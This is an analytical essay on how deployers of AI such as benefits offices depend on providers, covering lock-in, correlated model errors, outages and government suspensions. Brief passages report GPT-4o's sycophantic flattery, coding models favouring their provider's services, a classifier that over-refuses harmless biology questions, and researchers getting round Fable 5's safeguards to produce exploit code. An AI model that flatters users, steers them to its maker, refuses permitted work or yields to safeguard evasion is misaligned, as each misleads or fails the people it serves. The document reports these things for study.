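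### Whether a shared system makes errors easier to prove

People also make unfair decisions, and those can be harder to challenge. Suppose ten caseworkers each wrongly stop payments to 72 honest people a month, and each caseworker makes a different kind of mistake. If a tenth of those people appeal, a lawyer who collects the 72 appeals will find only about seven examples of each kind, and the office can blame each kind on one careless employee. If a single model wrongly stops payments to the same 720 people, all 72 appeals may trace back to one entry on the form. With access to the model, the lawyer could also submit two claims that differ only in that entry and compare the results. The same test would be less reliable with a caseworker, who might remember the first claim.

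There is evidence for this advantage. After the government conceded that averaging was unlawful, it announced refunds for 470,000 Robodebt debts, including those of people who had never appealed. The 555 subpostmasters could challenge one system in court instead of disputing the accounts of 555 branches. In Medicare Advantage, one contractor, naviHealth, handled half of all requests for skilled nursing care. HHS OIG could therefore find that naviHealth denied 14 percent of them, compared with 11 percent for insurers that reviewed requests themselves, and that insurers reversed 97 percent of naviHealth's denials that were appealed. If hundreds of small reviewers had handled these requests, each would have had too few appeals to show a clear pattern.

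But someone has to collect the cases first. Each subpostmaster saw only their own accounts, while the Post Office could see complaints from the whole country. The operator of a shared system also has more to lose by admitting a fault, since one admission can reopen thousands of decisions. It therefore has a reason to fight challenges hard, or to settle early with the few people who sue so that no court rules on the system. Until someone wins a challenge, a shared system can also harm many more people than one caseworker could.

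The advantage also shrinks when many deployers use the same provider. Workday's tools screened applicants for a large number of employers, so a rejected applicant could not easily tell whether the tool or the employer had turned her down. A US court rejected Workday's argument that only its customers could be liable, which may allow applicants to challenge the tool. Pi and colleagues still list the case as unresolved.

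A shared system therefore makes a pattern of errors easier to prove, but mainly for those who can obtain records of many cases, such as a regulator, a court or a well-funded group of claimants. An individual with one letter and one payslip gains little until one of them takes up the case. Even if a court ruled against the benefits office, the office could not fix a hosted model without the provider's help.

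## How switching costs weaken an organisation's leverage over its AI provider

When the benefits office complains that its model flags too many honest people, the provider decides how much work to put into fixing the model. Ignoring the complaint might lose the provider a customer if the office could move to a competitor next month. But if moving would take a year and cost half a million dollars, the provider can give the complaint low priority and still get paid.

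### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman analysed this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Unhappy customers can leave, which he called *exit*, or complain, which he called *voice*. A seller who loses customers learns that something is wrong but often not what. A customer who complains can explain the fault, and the seller has more reason to listen if that customer could also leave.

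But when customers can leave too easily, they may put less pressure on a provider to improve. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which remained poor despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about quality switched to lorries instead of demanding a better railway, and the railway could rely on public money to cover the loss. Similarly, the most careful offices might abandon a faulty AI model at the first sign of trouble, leaving the provider with customers who hardly check the model. The customers who help most to get faults corrected are probably those who could leave but would rather stay.

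### What makes leaving costly

Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, lists several costs of moving from one AI model to another. In the benefits office, they would look something like this:

- Staff have written prompts and tests around the habits of one model. They would have to rewrite the prompts and check the results again.
- The model has connections to the claims database and other software, each with its own credentials and access rights.
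- The provider stores past conversations and personal settings, which are hard to transfer.

The office may also have signed a contract for several years. Its caseworkers have learned where this model tends to go wrong, and they would have to learn another model's weaknesses. If they can no longer decide claims unaided, the office can't process claims manually while it switches. It may also be unable to tell which of two models decides better. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, warns that firms that only buy software may lack the skill to evaluate it or to replace it with their own.

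Experience with a model can create lock-in. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a formal model in which a deployer gets better at adapting one provider's models the more it uses them. The provider may then charge a low fee at first, so that the deployer builds up experience and stays when a competitor arrives. A low introductory fee is therefore poor evidence that the deployer will find it easy to leave. The provider has a harder time keeping the deployer if the experience also helps with other models. For example, a caseworker's knowledge of how payslips get misread would carry over to a new model, but phrases that happen to work on the old one might not.

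Suppose the new filing rules make the model wrongly stop payments to 270 more honest people a month, and each wrong decision still costs $600. If the office bears $100 of that and the claimant bears the rest, the fault costs the office $27,000 a month, or $324,000 a year. Moving to a competitor whose model doesn't have the fault costs $500,000. An office that plans one year ahead will stay, and a provider that knows these figures has little reason to fix the fault quickly. If moving cost only $100,000, the office would recover the expense in less than four months.

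### How lock-in could lead to more harm

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how switching costs could make AI systems less safe. In the model, a provider first chooses how open its system is to inspection (*t*) and how much effort to put into preventing harm (*e*). The deployer then chooses how closely to monitor the system (*m*). Harm occurs with probability θ − *e*, where θ is the probability of harm if the provider makes no effort to prevent it.

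A regulator can penalise the provider only if there is evidence. With the values Burnat and Davidson use in their example, the probability of evidence is

*p* = 1 − exp(−*t* − *m*)

so both openness and monitoring make evidence more likely. Monitoring costs the deployer money, and it pays off only if the deployer can use what it finds to recover some of its losses. Let δ be the share it could recover, given evidence, if it could leave for free. A switching cost of *s* reduces this to

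*effective recourse* = δ / (1 + *s*)

If δ is 1, a deployer can recover half its loss when its switching cost is 1, but only a tenth when its switching cost is 9.

As *s* rises, the deployer gains less from evidence, so it monitors less. Less evidence then reaches the regulator, so the provider expects smaller penalties and puts less effort into preventing harm. The provider also makes its system no more open than buyers require, because further openness would only increase the risk of a penalty. Its paperwork therefore looks the same however much it has cut its safety effort. Burnat and Davidson call this *proxy compliance*.

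In their example, θ is 0.6, buyers require an openness of 0.2, and the other parameters are 1. Let Δ be the extra exposure to penalties that independent audits create. The two sides' choices must then satisfy

*m* = (0.6 − *e*) / (1 + *s*) × exp(−0.2 − *m*)

*e* = 1 − exp(−0.2 − *m*) / (1 + *m*) + Δ

with *e* capped at 0.6, where no harm remains. *Portability*, the ability to take data, prompts and tools to another provider, lowers *s*.

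| Setting | *s* | Δ | Monitoring | Prevention effort | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no independent audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Portability alone | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Portability and independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

Portability alone cuts expected harm by about 27 percent. With both reforms, the provider prevents all harm, so the deployer has nothing to detect and stops monitoring.

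Portability is less necessary in this example than the table makes it look. A strong audit would be enough on its own, because any Δ above about 0.42 brings harm to zero whatever the switching cost. Without an audit, the equations give an expected harm of about 0.21 even if switching is free, and 0.42 if it is impossible. Weak evidence therefore does more damage here than lock-in, which Burnat and Davidson describe as an amplifier.

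Nobody has tested the model on real deployers, and the numbers are illustrative. Burnat and Davidson assume that switching costs reduce recourse, so the example can't show that they do. They also assume that a deployer gains from evidence only by recovering its losses. A real benefits office that discovered the fault could send the affected claims to caseworkers, and an office that couldn't switch providers might watch the AI more closely for that reason. The model has a single provider and a single period, so it leaves out the effects of reputation and competition. Δ counts only audits that work, so auditors who depend on the provider's goodwill will add little to it.

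### Evidence on actual switching

If switching costs were very high, the leading providers should keep their customers even when cheaper models catch up. Taboga estimates weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which programmers can send requests to many providers' models. He measures use in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The third column covers the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which customers can't download.

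| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models of the four US firms (trillion tokens) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four firms lost most of their share in six months, so their lead was not secure. But use of their closed models nearly tripled in that time, while use of all other models grew about sixteenfold. The figures don't separate existing customers who moved from new ones who started elsewhere. OpenRouter's users have also chosen a service that makes switching easy, whereas a government office with a three-year contract would find it much harder to switch.

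A large price difference can apparently outweigh the cost of switching providers. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude models to DeepSeek, a Chinese provider, and saved several million dollars. But the office would not make a comparable saving by switching because of a fault that mostly hurts claimants.

Taboga also cites data from May to September 2025, when closed models handled about 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, while open models cost $0.23 and reached about 90 percent of the closed models' performance. He infers that avoiding migration is one of the things customers pay for. This is doubtful because migration is so easy on OpenRouter. Many of these customers may have needed the last 10 percent of performance, or trusted the closed models' providers more.

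Klotz argues that dependence on AI providers is generally weaker than dependence on traditional business software, because several providers offer comparable models and a company that uses one of them to write its own software still owns the code. His argument is conceptual and includes no data on companies switching providers. Some deployers also use several providers at once. Xu and colleagues mention the programming tool Cursor, which combines models from several developers. A deployer that already runs two models on the same task has done much of the work needed to stop using either one, but a deployer that uses one for claims and the other for letters may find it hard to leave either provider.

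### Code that favours the provider's services

AI coding tools can create new dependence when they choose which outside services a program will use. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that required a service, such as file storage or translation, that several companies offer. Ten of the models were linked to Google, Amazon, IBM, Alibaba or Microsoft, with OpenAI grouped under Microsoft. Models from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI served as a comparison. If a Google model chose Google's services in 60 percent of programs and the comparison models did so in 40 percent, its bias towards Google would be 20 percentage points.

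When the models wrote single pieces of code, six of the ten showed a statistically significant bias towards their own provider's services. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest bias, at 18.8 points. When it worked as an agent and built a ten-file program, its bias rose to 39.2 points. All seven linked models tested as agents showed some bias.

Listing the alternatives in the prompt did not reliably reduce bias. The bias fell from 51.0 to 10.6 points for Amazon's Nova Pro agent but rose from 13.1 to 19.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

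Early choices also tended to persist. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, Google's services made up about 90 percent of its choices in later files that had no technical need for them. The first choice may not have caused the later ones, since a model that usually picks Google services, whatever the first file used, would produce much the same figure. Catal and colleagues did not test Anthropic's models, and they do not claim that any provider intended the bias.

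A benefits office that lets an agent write its claims software could therefore end up getting storage, logins and translation from one company without anyone there having decided to. Owning the code, as Klotz recommends, would help less if much of it worked only with that company's services. But coding agents could also make the code cheaper to rewrite, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

### Path dependence and its critics

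Economists have long disagreed about whether lock-in can keep an inferior technology in use. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), Paul David argued that lock-in kept the QWERTY keyboard dominant even though people could type faster on a rival layout, Dvorak. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. Economists call such a process *path dependent*, because the outcome depends on early events that may have been accidental.

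In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), W. Brian Arthur showed how an early lead can lock in one technology. To apply his argument to AI, suppose that offices choose between models A and B one after another. Half get 10 points more value from A than from B, and the other half get 10 points more from B. Each office that already uses a model adds one point to its value, for example through shared tools and trained staff. Once one model leads by more than 10 offices, every later office chooses it, even those that would otherwise have preferred the other. Which model wins depends on the order in which the offices happened to choose.

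Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed David's history in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). The best-known evidence for the Dvorak layout came from US Navy tests during the Second World War, in which Dvorak was probably involved. A 1956 study for the US General Services Administration found no advantage in retraining typists on Dvorak over giving them more practice on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued more generally that staying with an inferior technology is wasteful only if the benefit of changing exceeds the cost, and that in that case somebody can usually make money by organising the change.

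The OpenRouter figures give Liebowitz and Margolis some support, since a large early lead on OpenRouter did not last. The benefits office is a harder case for them. The fault costs the office and its claimants a combined $1.94 million a year, and moving would cost $500,000, so staying is wasteful even by their standard. The claimants would gain most from a change, but they don't choose the model and have no practical way to pay the office to replace it.

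### The US government's exit from Anthropic

The US government's 2026 order that its agencies stop using Anthropic's models gives some idea of how long a large customer needs to leave an AI provider. The Department of Defense wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but allowed agencies such as the Department of Defense six months to phase it out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove the products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, which set a deadline of 2 September.

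A federal judge in California blocked the government-wide order to cut ties with Anthropic on 26 March, along with one of two formal designations of the company as a supply-chain risk. The GSA then restored Anthropic to its purchasing lists, and on 27 August the judge ruled permanently in the company's favour. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the ruling bars the government from ordering all agencies to cut ties but lets the Pentagon choose another provider.

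The Pentagon's own exclusion of Claude still stands. It rests on a second designation under a different law, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation two to one on 25 September. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

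Public accounts give only a rough idea of how long the replacement took. By 1 May, nine weeks after the President's order, the department had agreed to use models from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems. But it used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks with Anthropic had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). After the appeals court's ruling of 25 September, a spokesperson told MeriTalk (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*) that the department had "ceased the use of Anthropic products".

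That was more than three weeks after the deadline, but the department may have stopped using Claude earlier, or may not have stopped completely. On 20 November Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, was asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude at all. Freedom Bunker quotes him as ruling out "war activities", supply-chain work and tasks that Anthropic prohibits, which is narrower than the spokesperson's statement. Neither official said when individual systems changed over, what this cost or whether the new models worked as well. The government allowed six months for the move, and nobody has published how long it took.

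Contractors also have to stop using Anthropic's technology, even though they were not part of the dispute. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises them to look for indirect as well as direct uses. Finding the indirect ones could take a while for a company whose suppliers have built Claude into their own products. Harris and Cho cite early reports that some defence contractors stopped using Claude after the February announcement while others waited.

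The dispute also shows that a customer's threat to leave can fail. The Pentagon could afford to switch to another provider, but Anthropic still refused its terms. The contract was worth up to $200 million in total, or about 1.4 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, which was running at $14 billion in February. The Pentagon was also using its leverage to remove limits that Anthropic regarded as safeguards, so a powerful customer will not necessarily ask for a safer system. A single benefits office would have far less leverage, unless other offices affected by the same fault joined its complaint.

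## What happens when many users rely on the same model and provider

Twenty benefits offices with the same complaint would have more influence over their provider than one. But offices that share a model also share its mistakes, and when the provider's service stops, they all lose it. Researchers call reliance on one model, or on models that make similar mistakes, a *monoculture*, after the farming term for growing a single crop, which one disease can destroy.

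### Two checks that miss the same errors

Suppose the benefits office has a second model check the first one's work, and each model misses 10 percent of errors. If the two miss errors independently, an error gets past both with probability 0.10 × 0.10, or 1 percent. If they tend to miss the same errors, more will get through. For two checks that each miss a share *p* of errors, with a correlation of ρ between their misses,

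*joint miss rate* = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the rate for independent checks, and the second is the extra overlap.

| Correlation (ρ) | Errors that both models miss | Share of the first model's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The office can't tell which row it is in unless someone investigates claims that both models passed. Agreement between the models is a poor guide. On faulty cases, independent models agree 82 percent of the time and models with a correlation of 0.5 agree 91 percent, so a manager who takes agreement as a sign of reliability would prefer the correlated pair, which is worse.

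### Kleinberg and Raghavan's result

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan gave the best-known formal argument against monoculture in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In their model, two firms hire from the same applicants, one after the other in random order. Each firm ranks the applicants with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking, with the same mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that both firms can choose the algorithm and hire worse applicants overall than if both had used their human evaluators.

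An invented example shows how this can happen. Three people apply, one outstanding and two ordinary, and each firm hires one of them. A human evaluator ranks the outstanding applicant first 60 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 70 percent of the time. Otherwise, the outstanding applicant is equally likely to be placed second or third.

| What the firms use | Firm A hires the outstanding applicant | Firm B does | One of them does |
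|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own evaluators | 44% | 44% | 88% |
| A uses the algorithm, B its evaluator | 50.5% | 40.5% | 91% |
| Both use the algorithm | 42.5% | 42.5% | 85% |

Each of two firms does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. An outstanding applicant is then more likely to get neither job. If the algorithm ranks her last, both firms pass her over, whereas a second evaluator would have assessed her independently.

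The loss occurs even without distribution shift, but it disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. If the algorithm ranked the outstanding applicant first 80 percent of the time, one of the two firms would hire her 90 percent of the time, which is more often than with the two evaluators.

### People whom every system rejects

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures how often separate systems fail the same individual. Its measure, *outcome homogenisation*, is the share of people whom all the systems fail, divided by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If two banks each wrongly reject 10 percent of good applicants, and their errors are independent, 1 percent should be rejected by both. If 5.5 percent are rejected by both, the ratio is 5.5.

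In the paper's experiments, training systems on the same data reliably increased homogenisation. Building them on the same *foundation model*, a general model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. Knowing whether two offices use the same foundation model is therefore not enough to tell whether they will make the same mistakes.

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, explain why mistakes that come from shared data can be hard to overcome. Some mistakes come from chance in the training process, and training another model on the same data may avoid them. Others occur because the data contain nobody like the person in question. Suppose one claimant in 1,000 has an unusual but legitimate kind of income, and several developers train models on the same 3,000 claims. There is a 5 percent chance that none of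 those claims comes from such a person, in which case every model may wrongly flag these claimants. Using 6,000 claims would reduce that chance to about 0.25 percent, but training more models on the original 3,000 would not reduce it.

### Whether language models err alike

Language models from different companies often give the same wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. In a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the figure was 42.3 percent, compared with 12.7 percent for random choice.

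In both sets, models from the same company agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. So if models keep improving, a customer who picks a second provider for variety may get less of it.

These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They can't be used as ρ in the formula, which depends on how often both are wrong. Suppose a checker flags any answer that differs from its own, and that it and the model it checks each get 20 percent of questions wrong, independently of each other. Both are then wrong on 4 percent of questions. If they give the same wrong answer in 60 percent of those cases, 2.4 percent of all answers are errors that the checker confirms. If they chose at random among three wrong options, the figure would be 1.3 percent. If the models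 also tended to fail on the same questions, more errors would get through.

Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model as a judge and marking other models' answers against its own. The judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own mistakes. It also understated the accuracy of better models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong. A benefits office that used its present model to compare replacements could therefore choose one with the same faults. Kim and colleagues recommend testing each pair of model and judge on questions with verified answers.

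A second model can still help if the first one's mistake came from its instructions, as in Shin's radiology test, where the second model had a different question to answer.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real résumés, in which every firm advertised the same job and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants independently and at random, only 0.3 percent would have got none. If all 20 had used the same model, 75 percent would have got none, because every firm would have interviewed the same people.

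These figures are hard to interpret as harm, because some applicants were presumably unsuited to the job and 20 careful recruiters would have rejected them too. Peng and Garg, two of the study's researchers, have also argued that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because about the same number of people get hired either way and those whom the shared model favours can choose among several offers. A good applicant whom the model always ranks low does not share in that benefit.

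### How much of the overlap comes from hard questions

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that such findings depend on what a researcher counts as independence. Garg and Raghavan are questioning research they contributed to, since Garg co-wrote the study of correlated errors and Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 hiring paper.

Two unrelated models can be wrong on the same questions more often than their overall error rates suggest, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and each model gets 2 percent of the easy ones and 38 percent of the hard ones wrong. Each is then wrong on 20 percent of the test. Both are wrong on 7.2 percent of the questions, compared with the 4 percent expected from multiplying their overall error rates, since most of their mistakes fall on the hard questions.

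Jo and colleagues reanalysed Kim and colleagues' data with a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability, and allows for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. Most of the excess agreement shrank, and some strong positive correlations became slightly negative.

However, the method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so questions in a blind spot shared by every model will look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models' errors barely seemed correlated, and the correlation appeared only as they added models from other companies. They can't say whether the models in the smaller dataset really err independently or are all so similar that the method can't detect the correlation. They also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement.

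When an office has one model check another, an error that both miss gets through whatever the reason, but the reason affects the remedy. If the models share a blind spot, a caseworker or a model trained on different data might catch the error. If the claim is hard for anyone to judge, a third model will add little, and the office needs better evidence, which it could get by calling the claimant's employer, for example.

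### Whether people pick up the models' errors

Errors shared by AI models would do more damage if people who consult the models adopted those errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for evidence of this on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. Spiro first asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions with known answers. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

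Any competent forecasters would show some of that correlation. If three of them give an event a 70 percent chance and it doesn't happen, all three are off by 70 points, although 70 percent may have been a sensible estimate. The comparison with people also relies on figures from other research that used different questions.

Spiro then examined 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Human forecasts moved towards the models' estimates, but their movement towards the truth explained this shift. The models' remaining influence was not statistically significant (p = 0.36).

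This is weak evidence that the errors don't spread. The study had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It compared forecasts from before November 2022 with forecasts from after 1 February 2023, and the three models came out later, so nobody could have consulted them. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models and had little reason to defer to them. Caseworkers who approve drafts all day are in a different position, as were the doctors whose diagnostic scores were lower when GPT-4o's advice contained errors.

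### The outages of 3 September 2026

When a hosted model goes down, its users also lose access at the same time. On 3 September 2026, three large providers had outages that overlapped for about an hour and a half. The times below come from ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, except the start of xAI's outage, which comes from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

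| Provider | Start (Pacific time) | Resolved | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6:23 am | 9:16 am | Infrastructure issues |
| xAI | 6:30 am | 10:05 am | Outage at its Memphis data centre |
| OpenAI | about 7:43 am | 9:15 am | A routing error |

Only xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, traced its outage to a particular site. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* reports that the company also apologised to unnamed "compute partners". Anthropic could be one of them, because it agreed in May to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre. Claude and xAI's chatbot Grok may therefore have failed for the same reason. But Anthropic also uses other suppliers, and according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, none of the companies has linked the incidents.

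The link to OpenAI is more speculative. Some users suggested that people who couldn't reach Claude or Grok had switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI's trouble started more than an hour after the others', which is consistent with this, but a routing error can have many causes. ITPro found no support for another suspicion, that a shared cloud or network supplier caused the outages. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no downtime in their cloud services, and the network company Cloudflare said it was operating normally.

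User reports can't settle the question either. The best-known collection is Ookla's Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working. A sudden rise in reports can reveal an outage before the provider admits it. But people may blame the wrong company, and a popular service will get more reports than a small one for the same fault. If a hosted model fails inside a benefits office's software, claimants won't report it, because they don't know which model the office uses. On 3 September, some people also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google had not confirmed a widespread outage.

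An office that pays for a backup provider needs the two providers to fail at different times. The formula for two checks also applies here. If each provider is down 1 percent of the time and their outages are independent, both are down at the same time for less than an hour a year. If their outages have a correlation of 0.5, the overlap is about 44 hours a year. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that customers can't judge this risk when providers don't explain overlapping failures.

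A few hours without the model do little harm in a benefits office, because everyone notices the outage at once and most claims can wait that long. The same outage might do more harm in an emergency department, where patients may need treatment immediately.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, a government order made Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 unavailable for almost three weeks. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to selected organisations that used it for cyber defence.

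On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and a second model for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

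Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could do the same, a claim it had an interest in making. Anthropic also said the Commerce Department's letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

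The legal basis was export control. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the letter required the company to get US permission before any foreign national used the models. The Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs an export licence, and Just Security notes that the department has done so fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the letter the first known use of such powers against a particular frontier model.

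Lawyers were unsure about the order. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog notes that nobody has settled whether a provider "exports" anything when its model answers a prompt from abroad. The official in charge of export controls later told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

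The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms the next day and to other companies' cloud services soon after.

The Commerce Department, Anthropic and Amazon all influenced whether Fable 5 stayed in use. Amazon's findings prompted the shutdown, Commerce could order it, and Anthropic could carry it out the same day. Organisations that had built the model into their work had no such influence. They got no warning, and they couldn't read the private letter until Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

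The episode offers some reassurance to people who fear that nobody could stop a widely used model. Anthropic says it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and it removed the model within hours. It accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a transparent process set out in law. Such a process would matter to deployers too, because governments can use the same power to block a model that works well for them, without giving them a chance to dispute the grounds.

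Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8. Greenberg Traurig advised them to look for software that called the suspended models indirectly, and to consider whether a substitute needed new validation. A benefits office would have had to do much of the retesting that makes switching expensive, with no time to plan it. A second American provider might not have been a safe alternative either. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 later that month, it first limited the model to selected partners at the government's request, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

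Fable 5 also came back with a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic, which trained it, says it blocks the technique Amazon had found in over 99 percent of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints from some users that the model now refused basic biology questions as well. Because Anthropic applied the classifier to every user at once, they all got both the fix and the extra false alarms.

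### One repair for everyone

The same central control makes repair much easier. If 20 offices like the one in the invented example share the model, the model's nine months of extra errors affect 48,600 honest people instead of 2,430. But one repair by the provider ends the problem in every office, including those that never noticed it.

Sharing a model could also shorten the nine months. Successful appeals rose from 36 to 58 a month in a single office, which a busy manager might overlook. Across 20 offices they would rise from 720 to about 1,150, many of them about the same entry on the form. If the provider noticed this after one month instead of six, and still needed two months to decide and one to repair, the model would flag an extra 21,600 honest people instead of 48,600. The offices would have to send their appeal results to the provider, and someone there would have to read them.

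Suppose each office had its own model and still took nine months to correct a fault. If the new rules caused faults in only six of the 20 models, those models would flag an extra 14,580 honest people, fewer than the shared model would even with fast detection. If the rules caused faults in nine or more, the shared model with fast detection would flag fewer. If the separate models would all fail on the same new forms, the offices gain little from having different models and have to repair each one.

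### GPT-4o's rollback and retirement

In April 2025, OpenAI spread a fault to all ChatGPT users through an update, then repaired it centrally. The company finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April. This version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed what they said, even when this could harm them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. Users had the faulty version for about four days and didn't have to install anything to get rid of it.

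OpenAI's usual tests had not revealed the model's sycophancy. Evaluation results were good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The company had also begun to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this weakened the influences that had limited sycophancy.

Replacing GPT-4o altogether was much harder. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, although OpenAI's own tests had found GPT-5 less sycophantic. Some needed time to adapt work they did with GPT-4o, while others missed its warmth. OpenAI restored it for paying users within days. The company finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day.

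The April rollback restored a version that people already knew, whereas the August change took away one they had grown attached to. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, and someone who found the older model better for writing fiction had a good reason to object. But some defenders of GPT-4o may have valued the flattery that OpenAI was trying to reduce. Anthropic's study of Claude.ai found above-average ratings in conversations where users appeared to have adopted a false belief, so the people a model misleads won't necessarily welcome its replacement.

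### Open-weight models

An *open-weight* model is one whose trained parameters the developer publishes, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run it. The developer can't withdraw downloaded copies or repair them remotely.

| Event | Hosted model | Open-weight model on the deployer's computers |
|---|---|---|
| The developer repairs a fault | Every user gets the repair | Each deployer has to install it |
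| An update makes the model worse | Every user may get the update | The deployer can keep the old version |
| The developer withdraws the model | Users lose access | Existing copies still work |
| A claimant disputes an old decision | The provider must still have that version | The deployer can rerun the case if it kept the version and its settings |

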